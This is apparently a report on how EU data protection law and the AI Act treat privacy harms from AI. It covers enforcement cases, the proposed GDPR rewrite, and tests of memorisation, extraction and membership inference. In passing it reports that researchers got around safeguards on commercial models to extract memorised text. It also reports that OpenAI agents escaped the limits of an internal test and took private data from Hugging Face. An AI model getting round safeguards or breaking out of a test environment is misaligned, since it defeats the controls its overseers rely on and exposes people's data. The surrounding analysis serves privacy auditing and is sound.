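CK won on the law, but by then she had held a final, unenforced judgment for more than five years. The Court of Justice also did not settle her dispute. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the national court must apply the ruling. Few people would persist this long over €10 a month. The judgment mainly helps later applicants, who can cite it when a company refuses to explain a decision. If the GDPR does not help them because a person took part in the decision, Article 86 of the AI Act may.

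### Enforcement against companies that build or use AI

Regulators can act for many people at once. The table lists five cases against companies that used personal data in automated or AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, brought the two American cases. Both cases settled, so no court tested the harm the FTC alleged.

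| Case | Harm | Legal ground | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, US, 2021 | Photo app applied face recognition to users who had not agreed, and kept photos after they left | Deception | Delete the photos, the face data and the algorithms built from them | None, settled |
| Rite Aid, US, 2023 | False face matches led shop staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers | Unfair practices; breach of an earlier data security order | Five-year ban on face recognition for surveillance; delete images and resulting algorithms | None, settled |
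| Clearview AI, Netherlands, 2024 | Copied billions of photos from the internet into a face search database | Unlawful use of biometric data; poor notice; ignored access requests | €30.5 million fine, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations | None; the company did not object in time |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | Trained ChatGPT on personal data without settling the legal basis first | No adequate legal basis; poor notice; unreported data breach; no age checks | €15 million fine; six-month public information campaign | Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 |
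| Financial company, Hamburg, 2025 | Automatically refused credit cards to people with good credit and did not explain why | Duties to inform and to give access | €492,000 fine | None known |

The Clearview and OpenAI cases rested mainly on rules about how companies may collect or use data. Clearview's database would have been unlawful even if it had never produced a false match and a trained officer had checked every search. The Dutch authority also found that Clearview had not been transparent enough, but better notices would not have made the collection lawful. The Italian authority objected to both OpenAI's notices and its legal basis.

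The FTC's case against Everalbum involved both disclosure and consent. The FTC alleged deception, which concerns what a company tells people. But the promise Everalbum broke was about consent to face recognition, and the order made the company delete what it had built without that consent. If Everalbum had honestly told users that face recognition was on by default, it might have avoided the deception claim while continuing the practice.

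The Hamburg fine was clearly based on a transparency duty. When customers asked why the company had turned them down, it did not give them adequate answers. The fine did not depend on whether the automated refusals themselves were lawful.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid comes closest to the duties of oversight and robustness. According to the FTC, the pharmacy chain had not tested the accuracy of its facial recognition system before using it, let staff enrol poor-quality images, trained employees badly and did not track false alarms. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts from over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle, for a single enrolled image. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. No US statute specifically required the company to test the system or train its overseers, so the FTC treated these failures as unfair to customers.

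The FTC also used its power against false claims about accuracy. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, had advertised its product as free of racial and gender bias without evidence. The settlement bars the company from making such claims without proper testing. A seller that makes no claim about accuracy faces little risk of this kind of case, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare an accuracy figure.

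The remedies differ in their effect on privacy, because deleting an algorithm deprives a company of what it gained from the data, while a fine leaves the model in use. Clearview has no base in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it. The French authority fined it €20 million in 2022, then a further €5.2 million for not complying with the authority's order. After the appeal in the OpenAI case, a company deciding how to train a model can no longer treat the Italian fine as settled authority. The proposed changes to the GDPR could settle the question of legal basis before another court rules on it.

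### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, as the data half of a package. The AI half became law in July 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes the aim as cutting companies' compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much a change to Article 22 alone would save.

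The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) contains the Commission's wording, which would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that such a decision is allowed only under the three exceptions. This part might change little in practice, since the Court of Justice already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

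A second change, which would have had more effect, would have allowed a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a rejected borrower can argue that automation was not necessary because the bank employs people who could have read the application. The new wording would have ruled out that argument. The Commission presented the change as a matter of legal certainty and said that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

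A reasonable argument for the change is that a strict rule gives lenders an incentive to add an employee who approves every automated decision, after which applicants may lose their rights to human intervention and an explanation. A lender that could automate openly would have to offer both. But those rights help only people who use them, and many would accept a refusal without asking for a review. The change would also remove any duty the bank might have had to involve a person from the start.

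*The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards and says the Commission's version tries to weaken it. The campaign group Liberties cites the Dutch welfare scandal as a warning about automated decisions. That example doesn't fit the contract exception well, because welfare offices make decisions under public law and have no contract to perform. The wider exception would mainly affect lenders, insurers and other companies.

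The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, soon dropped the amendment. In February 2026 the Cypriot presidency circulated a first compromise draft. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) concluded that the change to Article 22 appeared to have been removed, and welcomed this. The presidency's June list of GDPR changes, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), includes none to Article 22. However, the Commission's proposal is still formally pending, so Parliament could still support it.

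### AI training and the Council's position

The European Commission proposed a new article stating that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of "legitimate interests". This existing legal ground doesn't require consent, but the company's interests must outweigh those of the people concerned. Companies already rely on it to train AI, and the EU's data protection board has accepted that they can in some circumstances.

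By June, the Cypriot presidency had deleted the article and kept only a recital. The presidency argued that the safeguards mostly repeated the GDPR and that the law should not single out one technology. It also warned that special wording for AI might prejudge how companies and courts weigh the interests in individual cases.

The article returned under the Irish presidency as Article 88bis in the position that member states agreed on 21 October 2026. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the balancing test and the right to object remain. Training material may contain specially protected data only incidentally, and a company that finds such data must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

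The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, considers these safeguards empty. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies could use almost any data they have collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers, and that the rights mentioned in the article would apply even without the article. In noyb's reading, the law would assume that a company's interest in AI outweighs a person's privacy.

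The wording Cornelißen describes does not go that far, because an article that refers to legitimate interests still requires the balancing test. But noyb's concern has some support in the Council's own papers, since the Cypriot presidency feared in June that such an article could tilt the balance. A judge might well conclude that legislators named AI because they expected companies to win more often. Also, people can only use the right to object if they know that a company has their data, and someone named in an old forum post may never find out.

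Other changes would affect the rights that CK used. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A lender might have tried to use this against someone who wanted an explanation in order to contest a refusal of credit, even though the Court of Justice regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of that explanation. The February draft replaced the phrase with a requirement that the company demonstrate abusive intention. The October position would still make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, according to Cornelißen, and would require companies to report data breaches to the authorities only when the risk to people is high.

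Defenders of the package think the Council has been too cautious. The law firm Noerr reported in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that the Commission feared the member states' changes would undermine simplification and legal certainty. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat a step in completely the wrong direction. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

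Both camps lack evidence about the likely effects, because the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. Many governments complained about this during the negotiations. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the missing assessment was among Germany's objections. noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article, which could be consistent with its vote if it opposed the package for other reasons.

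None of this is law yet. Parliament had no position in late October, when *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) described the Council's text. Its political groups were still far apart earlier that month, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate a final text only after that, and until they adopt one, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the Court of Justice has interpreted them.

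## Technical tests of what AI models reveal about people

Someone whose old forum post ended up in a company's training data can ask the company what it holds, but the company may not know whether its model has retained the post. Training turns text into numerical parameters, called weights, which nobody can search for one person's details as they could a database. Researchers therefore have to test whether the trained model reproduces training text, responds differently to records from its training data than to other records, or can infer facts that nobody disclosed.

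### Memorisation and extraction

Memorisation means that a model retains specific training examples in a form that someone can recover. Extraction means recovering an example by getting the model to output it word for word or nearly so. Researchers commonly measure this by giving a model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it completes the rest.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Thirty-two contained contact details, such as phone numbers. Some strings had appeared in only one training document, so a model can memorise text without much repetition. GPT-2's training data was already public, which limited the damage. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues spent $200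 to recover more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT, including personal information about dozens of people. Both counts are minimums, because a longer search would probably have found more. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, another early model, GPT-J, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

More recent tests of commercial models have focused on copyrighted books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the companies' safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. Most of their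 experiments on other copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less.

The experiment shows that safeguards on a model's output can leave the underlying text in its weights, where a determined user may still extract it. The percentages do not estimate how much personal data a model would reveal, because duplication makes memorisation more likely. The web contains many copies of a famous novel, while somebody's home address may appear only once.

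A capable model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, because it can also guess predictable text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. The model had to produce either 10 or 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

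| Length of completion | Training passages completed exactly | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extraction (1.84 ÷ 7.54) could be guesswork. This matters for privacy because personal details are often short. If a company forms email addresses from first names and surnames, a model can produce an employee's address without having memorised it. A fair test would include invented employees for comparison. A correct guess could still expose a real employee, and reducing memorisation would not prevent that exposure.

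The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model has a 0.001 probability of producing a memorised passage on each attempt, an auditor who tries once will almost certainly miss it, but one who tries 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting it. Other passages are so improbable that nobody could obtain them by repeated sampling. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts. A regulator's result would therefore depend heavily on whether they measured what the model retains or what a realistic attacker could obtain.

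### Membership inference and rare, confident hits

Membership inference reveals whether a person's record was in the training data. The model does not have to reproduce anything, but the tester must already have the record. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence is statistical. The person may therefore find it harder to prove a leak than if the model had repeated a document.

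Average accuracy is a poor measure of this danger. Suppose two tests each cover 1,000 people whose records were in the training data (members) and 1,000 whose records were not.

| Test | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Overall accuracy | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 550 | 450 | 55% | 55% |
| B | 20 | 1 | 51% | 95% |

Test A is more accurate overall, but its flags are only slightly more reliable than chance, so it identifies nobody with confidence. Test B identifies 20 people with near certainty, even though its average accuracy is close to chance. These are often people with unusual records, and average accuracy does not reflect their risk. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests reporting the share of true members a test finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members.

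Even test B's flags would be less convincing if most of the people it examined were non-members. With 1,000 members and 100,000 non-members, the same rates would produce 20 correct flags and 100 false ones.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that many membership tests, which try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, barely beat chance. This held for most settings on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They attributed it to the size of the training data, the few times a model processes each text, and the blurred boundary between texts inside and outside the data. When a test had seemed to work, it was often because the members and non-members came from different periods, so the test could succeed by detecting a text's date.

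Weak results might also be due to weak tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 comparison models, an expense few auditors could afford. They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example from the training data above a random example from outside it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the AUC ranged from about 0.55 to 0.70 on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It rose to almost 0.80 when they trained one model with ten passes over the same data.

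The stronger test could identify training data, but only to a limited extent. Of the 1,000 passages it most confidently identified as training data in one model, 713 were members. The easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts to obtain with 90 per cent confidence. A company can therefore pass an extraction test and still fail a membership test.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, concluded that membership inference tests work on language models only when the tester can present multiple documents. A newspaper might therefore be able to show that a company trained a model on its archive, but someone with a single forum post probably could not.

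These findings offer little reassurance about a bank's scoring program or a hospital's diagnostic model. Such models often learn from far fewer records and process them repeatedly, and repetition made the test more successful in the experiments by Hayes and colleagues. The language models tested were also much smaller than the largest commercial ones, for which nobody outside the developer could realistically train thousands of comparison models.

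### Inferring facts that nobody disclosed

In attribute inference, someone uses a model to work out a characteristic that another person never revealed, such as an illness or income. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer people's location, income, sex and other characteristics from their Reddit comments, with accuracy of up to 85 per cent. The models used general associations between what people write and who they are, so they did not need to have memorised anything about the commenters.

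Assessors therefore cannot easily tell whether a correct inference comes from a person's own record or from patterns in the population. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, proposes a test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). An assessor would compare a model trained on the full data with one trained without the person's record. If only the first model supports the inference, the inference depends on that person's data. If both support it equally well, the inference comes from population patterns and does not count against the model's anonymity.

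Suppose a bank's program infers from a loan applicant's pharmacy payments that she has diabetes. If it would have made the same inference without being trained on her past records, it has not leaked those records, though the inference may still harm her.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy applies the same comparison to every possible record and puts a mathematical limit on the difference. The developer adds random noise during training so that including or excluding one record has little effect on the finished model. A training process *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

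Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the record can raise the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The parameter δ (delta) allows a small departure from that limit, and developers set it close to zero.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, consider an observer who is 50 per cent certain that the developer used the applicant's record. The odds are 1 to 1. After examining the model, the observer can multiply those odds by at most e¹, or about 2.72, which gives a maximum certainty of

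2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1) ≈ 73 per cent.

An observer who started at 1 per cent could reach only about 2.7 per cent. This limit holds no matter what else the observer knows or what attacks people invent later.

It also rules out the results of test B above. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members can correctly flag at most 0.27 per cent of members, whereas test B flagged 2 per cent.

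The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the observer could in theory go from 50 per cent to 99.97 per cent certainty. The protection also depends on what ε covers. If ε = 1 covers a single record and the applicant has three, the combined limit is ε = 3, and the observer could reach up to 95 per cent certainty about whether the developer used her data. A company that advertises a small ε without explaining what it covers has therefore disclosed very little.

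The noise that protects people also makes a model less accurate. Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that an image classifier trained with ε = 8 reached 81.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, whereas ordinary training exceeds 95 per cent. Accuracy tends to fall less when a developer starts from a model trained on public data and uses the private method only for the sensitive data.

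Google has used differential privacy to train the next-word prediction models in its Gboard phone keyboard. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but judged the model roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person, so somebody who appears in many sequences has weaker protection. The Gboard models and VaultGemma are much smaller than the leading general-purpose models, and Brännvall and colleagues note that developers of large models often choose a looser limit because a strict one would make predictions too imprecise.

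### Why a robust model can still leak

A model can be accurate, stable and hard to fool and still reveal its training data. For example, a scoring program could keep every past borrower's file and rate each new applicant by averaging the results of the 50 most similar borrowers. It might predict well, and one mistyped field would hardly change the score, but anyone who obtained a copy of the program would also have all the files.

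Some methods for making a model robust can increase leakage. In adversarial training, developers alter training examples to provoke mistakes and teach the model to give the right answer anyway. Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal found in 2019 that this could make image classifiers up to 4.5 times as vulnerable to membership inference, measured by how far the test's accuracy exceeded that of guessing. This is probably because the method forces a model to respond consistently to slight variations of each training example, which gives that example more influence on the model. The model then responds more confidently to its training examples than to new ones, and a membership test detects the difference.

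Later work showed that the trade-off is not inevitable. In 2020 Jamie Hayes found that robust models fitted their training data too closely less often than ordinary models under some conditions and more often under others, depending partly on the amount of training data. Both findings concern classifiers, so they do not show what happens when a company trains a chatbot to resist manipulation. But they do mean that a provider cannot use a good robustness score as evidence of confidentiality and needs to test for leakage after each change to the training method.

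### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so companies have a strong reason to describe their models as anonymous. In December 2024, the EDPB set out how authorities should assess such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and called for case-by-case assessment.

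A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that only a company's employees can access may therefore need less testing than one anybody can download. A model designed to supply personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

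The test results can have legal consequences. The EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the company then made the model truly anonymous. If the company cannot document effective anonymisation measures, an authority may conclude that the company has breached the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

The hardest part of the standard to test is its protection of every individual. Suppose an auditor tests a random sample of 1,000 people from a training set of 1 million and extracts nobody's data. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 3,000 people across the training set. The EDPB recognises part of this problem, since it accepts a successful test only as evidence of resistance to the attacks tested.

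Neither the opinion nor the July 2026 draft specifies how to design a test. Brännvall and colleagues want authorities to treat these tests like laboratory measurements, with a stated detection limit, bias and uncertainty. Testers would first have to show that their method finds deliberately planted leaks. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*, so the final guidelines may still address test design.

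### What could satisfy the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against confidentiality attacks where appropriate, but it does not require the model to be anonymous. A hospital's model might retain some personal data, have a valid legal basis under the GDPR and still meet Article 15 because the hospital controls access and limits what the model returns. The table compares how far each kind of evidence could support the claim that a model is anonymous and the claim that it meets Article 15.

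| Evidence | Claim that a model is anonymous | Claim of protection under Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction test with comparison text | One realistic success is strong evidence against it; failure covers only the methods tried | Shows whether safeguards reduce leakage |
| Membership test at a low false alarm rate | Can reveal exposed individuals but cannot clear people outside the test | Useful before and after a safeguard |
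| Comparison of models trained with and without a person's record | Closest to the EDPB's draft criterion, but costly for large models | Can show whether a leak comes from training data |
| Differential privacy | Strongest support, if ε is small and covers all of a person's data | Strong evidence of prevention, if the provider implemented it correctly |
| Documentation of data and training | Might suffice for a very simple model | Necessary background, but weak alone |

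No authority has set a pass mark for either claim. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has specified values for ε. The auditing company Eticas has proposed its own thresholds, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) links them to Article 15. A model gets the worst severity rating if testers can extract at least 30 per cent of the memorised personal data they look for. The company calls these thresholds a first calibration and says that a single leak may justify a more severe rating in regulated settings.

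A rate just below 30 per cent would plainly fail the EDPB's test, which requires an insignificant likelihood for each person. It would also be a weak defence under Article 15 if the provider could easily have reduced it. For a high-risk system, a more convincing file would report leakage before and after each safeguard, including for the most exposed records, and show that someone with no part in the decision to release the model ran the tests.

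The provider should run these tests before it deletes the training data, because afterwards nobody can repeat the comparison with and without a person's record. Testing early matters even more if the provider plans to publish the weights, because it can restrict or withdraw an online service when researchers discover a better attack, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Removing one person's influence from a model after training is also difficult to verify and can leave other people's records more exposed.

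## Which privacy harms the duties reach

A company whose model passes every leakage test can still invade people's privacy, because leaks are only one kind of privacy harm. Some harms occur before training, when a company copies people's photos from the internet. Others occur later, when an accurate model infers something a person wanted to keep private. Oversight, transparency and robustness duties help against only some of these harms.

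### Kinds of privacy harm

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of privacy. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argued that a theory of privacy should start from "the problems that create a desire for privacy" (quoted in *What's Privacy Good for?*, 2025). In 2006 he published a taxonomy of 16 activities that lead to privacy harms, divided into four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it and intruding on people.

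Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, used Solove's list to study how AI changes privacy risks. They examined 321 incidents from a public database and asked whether AI had created each risk, worsened it or made no real difference. They identified 12 risks that AI creates or worsens. For example, AI's ability to generate lifelike media created a new form of exposure, deepfake pornography, while its need for training data worsened surveillance. One risk, physiognomy, had no equivalent in Solove's list. It is the use of AI to guess traits such as sexual orientation from someone's appearance.

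The incidents show that these harms happen but not how often, because the database contains only incidents that journalists and other contributors notice. The researchers also checked 69 incidents without a privacy label and found privacy risks in 11, though none of a new kind. Their data ends in August 2023, before chatbots that remember past conversations became common.

The table lists seven harms from this work and rates how well each duty covers them under EU law, assuming that the high-risk duties already apply. "Only" in the last column marks harms that the three duties barely affect.

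| Harm | Oversight | Transparency | Robustness | Data protection law and bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection by scraping | None | Weak: summary of training sources | None | Only the GDPR and a ban on some scraping of faces |
| Surveillance and identification | Partial: can stop action on a false match | Partial: notice of some biometric systems | Partial: fewer false matches | GDPR; limits on police face recognition |
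| Inference of sensitive facts | Weak: the overseer must see the inputs | Partial: an explanation may reveal it | None | GDPR; bans on some biometric inferences |
| Exposure | Partial: if someone checks before release | Weak: a label does not undo it | Partial: security of high-risk systems | GDPR; ban on non-consensual intimate images |
| False statements about a person | Partial: if someone checks the facts | Weak: warns the audience | Partial: accuracy of high-risk systems | GDPR rules on accuracy and correction |
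| Use in another context | None | Weak: may reveal the source | None | Only the GDPR and a ban on social scoring |
| Exclusion from decisions about oneself | Weak: the person cannot demand it | Partial: notice and explanation | None | GDPR rights of access, correction and human intervention |

### Why the duties miss some harms

In 2022 a Californian artist with a rare illness found that LAION, a dataset used to train image generators, contained photos from what she thought was her private medical record. The human oversight duty in Article 14 would not have helped her, because it covers only the period when a system is in use. Robustness might make her photos harder to recover from a model but would not undo the copying. A public summary of training content might have named LAION but not her photos.

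The GDPR restricts the copying itself. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) advises companies to define precisely what they collect, filter out certain categories of data and skip websites that clearly oppose scraping. But a company may not have to inform people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, so someone like the artist might still learn of the copying only by chance. The final advice may differ from the draft, since the EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*).

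The AI Act itself bans only one kind of scraping. Nobody may market or use an AI system that builds a facial recognition database by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or CCTV. The ban does not cover a company that copies the same faces to train an image generator.

More accurate surveillance can help some people and harm others. Suppose cameras at a station compare 100,000 passers-by with a police watchlist, and a better model reduces false matches from 100 to 10. It spares 90 people a wrongful stop, and a second reviewer may spare some of the other ten. But the cameras still scan everyone, and they now find the people on the list more reliably. Lee and colleagues note that US police departments reportedly used Clearview's system to identify Black Lives Matter protesters. A more robust system would have identified more of them.

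Inference presents a similar problem. When the bank deduces an illness from pharmacy payments, robustness makes the deduction more reliable, and an overseer can object only after seeing those payments.

The AI Act bans companies from using biometric data to deduce someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, or to infer emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. These bans do not apply to the same inferences made from someone's shopping or written messages, which the GDPR governs instead.

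Robustness helps most against exposure, because Article 15 of the AI Act covers attacks on a high-risk system's confidential data. However, the Act does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market. In July 2026, according to KC and colleagues, OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions on an internal cybersecurity test, entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and retrieved a small amount of private information. The model mainly responsible had not been released, so the Act's duties may not have applied, although data protection law still covered any personal data.

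A false statement about a person is a privacy harm even though it reveals nothing true. If a chatbot tells an employer that a named candidate has a criminal record, the candidate suffers much as someone with a real record would. Article 15 of the EU AI Act would require accuracy from a high-risk hiring tool but not from a general chatbot. Telling the employer that the answer came from AI may encourage them to check it, but does not correct it. The candidate's right to have it corrected comes from the GDPR.

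The AI Act comes closest to Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity in its ban on social scoring. Nobody may use AI to rate people over time on their behaviour or personality if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Most reuse of data involves no such score and is limited mainly by the GDPR, which requires companies to collect data for a specified purpose and not process it further in ways incompatible with that purpose.

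Transparency is most useful against exclusion, Solove's term for keeping people ignorant of the data others hold about them and giving them no say in its use. Articles 26 and 86 of the AI Act address the ignorance, but leave it to other laws to give people a say in how their data is used.

### A harm made of lawful steps

KC and colleagues argue that reviews of individual systems can miss a harm that several systems cause together. In their example, X has survived cancer and lives in a country that lets survivors leave a past diagnosis off insurance applications. X tells a chatbot with its memory feature on about the fear of the cancer returning, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft leaves out the cancer but mentions routine hospital check-ups and time off work for health reasons. X submits the draft, and the insurer's program, which has no access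 to the chatbot, gives X a higher risk score.

When X confides in the chatbot, the transparency duty guarantees only that X knows the chatbot is a machine. The oversight and robustness duties do not apply, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. Better security would not help, because nobody breaks into its memory.

*When the chatbot drafts the answers*, X could still easily prevent the harm by deleting the hospital visits, but X has no training as an overseer and may not see why they matter. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment often accepted AI-drafted messages containing details they later rated as harmful to disclose. Article 50 does not require the provider to show X which memories influenced the draft.

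*When the insurer scores the application*, all three duties apply if the policy is life or health insurance. There is no robustness failure to fix, because the program has processed true answers as intended. An overseer could override the score but has no reason to connect the follow-ups with a confidential conversation.

Transparency helps most at this stage. If X asks for an explanation and learns that the hospital visits raised the score, X can trace them to the draft and may be able to rely on the national law. KC and colleagues stress that the explanation would lead back to words X personally submitted, which would make a complaint harder. The explanation also comes after the insurer has the information.

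They call such a harm *compositional* if it meets three conditions:

- each step is lawful on its own;
- each step is necessary, so that removing or changing any one would have prevented the harm;
- the whole chain takes information out of the setting where the person shared it, breaks that setting's norms and has a real effect on the person.

The example probably does not meet the first condition. If the national law also bars insurers from using indirect signs of a past cancer, the insurer has broken it. KC and colleagues reply that the insurer would not know this, and that only someone who reconstructed the whole chain would discover it. But a breach that is hard to detect is still unlawful. If the law protects only the diagnosis, every step may be lawful, but then the law is too narrow. Under such a law, even a survivor who had never used a chatbot could be charged more for mentioning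 the same visits.

The second condition depends on the questionnaire. If it asks directly about hospital visits, X has to mention them with or without the chatbot. The chatbot is a necessary part of the chain only if X would otherwise have left them out.

The remedy KC and colleagues propose suggests that a reviewer could find the problem by examining the chatbot alone, although they also claim that someone reviewing any single step would find nothing wrong. They want chatbots to keep track of the setting in which a user shared something and to restrict its use elsewhere. A reviewer who asked whether the chatbot might put health details into official forms could recommend this without knowing anything about the insurer. Reviewers miss the harm mainly because they ask whether the memory is secure, not because they look at one system at a time.

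The AI Act takes limited account of how AI systems interact. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse, which can result from interaction with other AI systems. But scoring a truthful form is the insurance program's intended use, not misuse, and its provider has to manage only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the program's design or technical information. The chatbot's provider could reduce the risk more easily but is not subject to the high-risk duties.

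The idea of compositional harm identifies a gap in responsibility, since neither company controls the other or sees the whole chain. The paper makes a theoretical argument without experiments, and it leaves open which combinations of memorisation, extraction, inference and transfer between settings do the most harm in practice.

### The case that the duties protect privacy

A defender of the AI Act could object that rating each duty separately underestimates their combined effect. Under Article 1, the Act aims to protect the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including the rights to private life and the protection of personal data. Article 14 requires oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights, so it covers risks to privacy.

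The defender could add that the Act was meant to work alongside other laws. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes it as a product safety law that incorporates a concern for individual rights, while the GDPR grants such rights directly. Article 2 leaves the GDPR in force, apart from specific permissions to use personal data. EU law may therefore cover a harm even where the table shows a gap.

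Some of the Act's duties could make the GDPR easier to enforce. Article 10 requires data governance practices that cover where a high-risk system's data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it. If the scoring program's provider records that a pharmacy collected payment data to process refunds, a data protection authority can ask why a bank's supplier has it. The Act also treats a malfunction that leads to a breach of fundamental rights law, which could include the GDPR, as a serious incident that the deployer must report to the provider and the authorities.

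Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not apply to most private employers. The bank would have to describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the program;
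- whom the program is likely to affect and how it could harm them;
- how staff will oversee it;
- what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not have to publish them. Since the 2026 omnibus, it can refer to or reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but anything the earlier assessment missed may also be missing from the new one.

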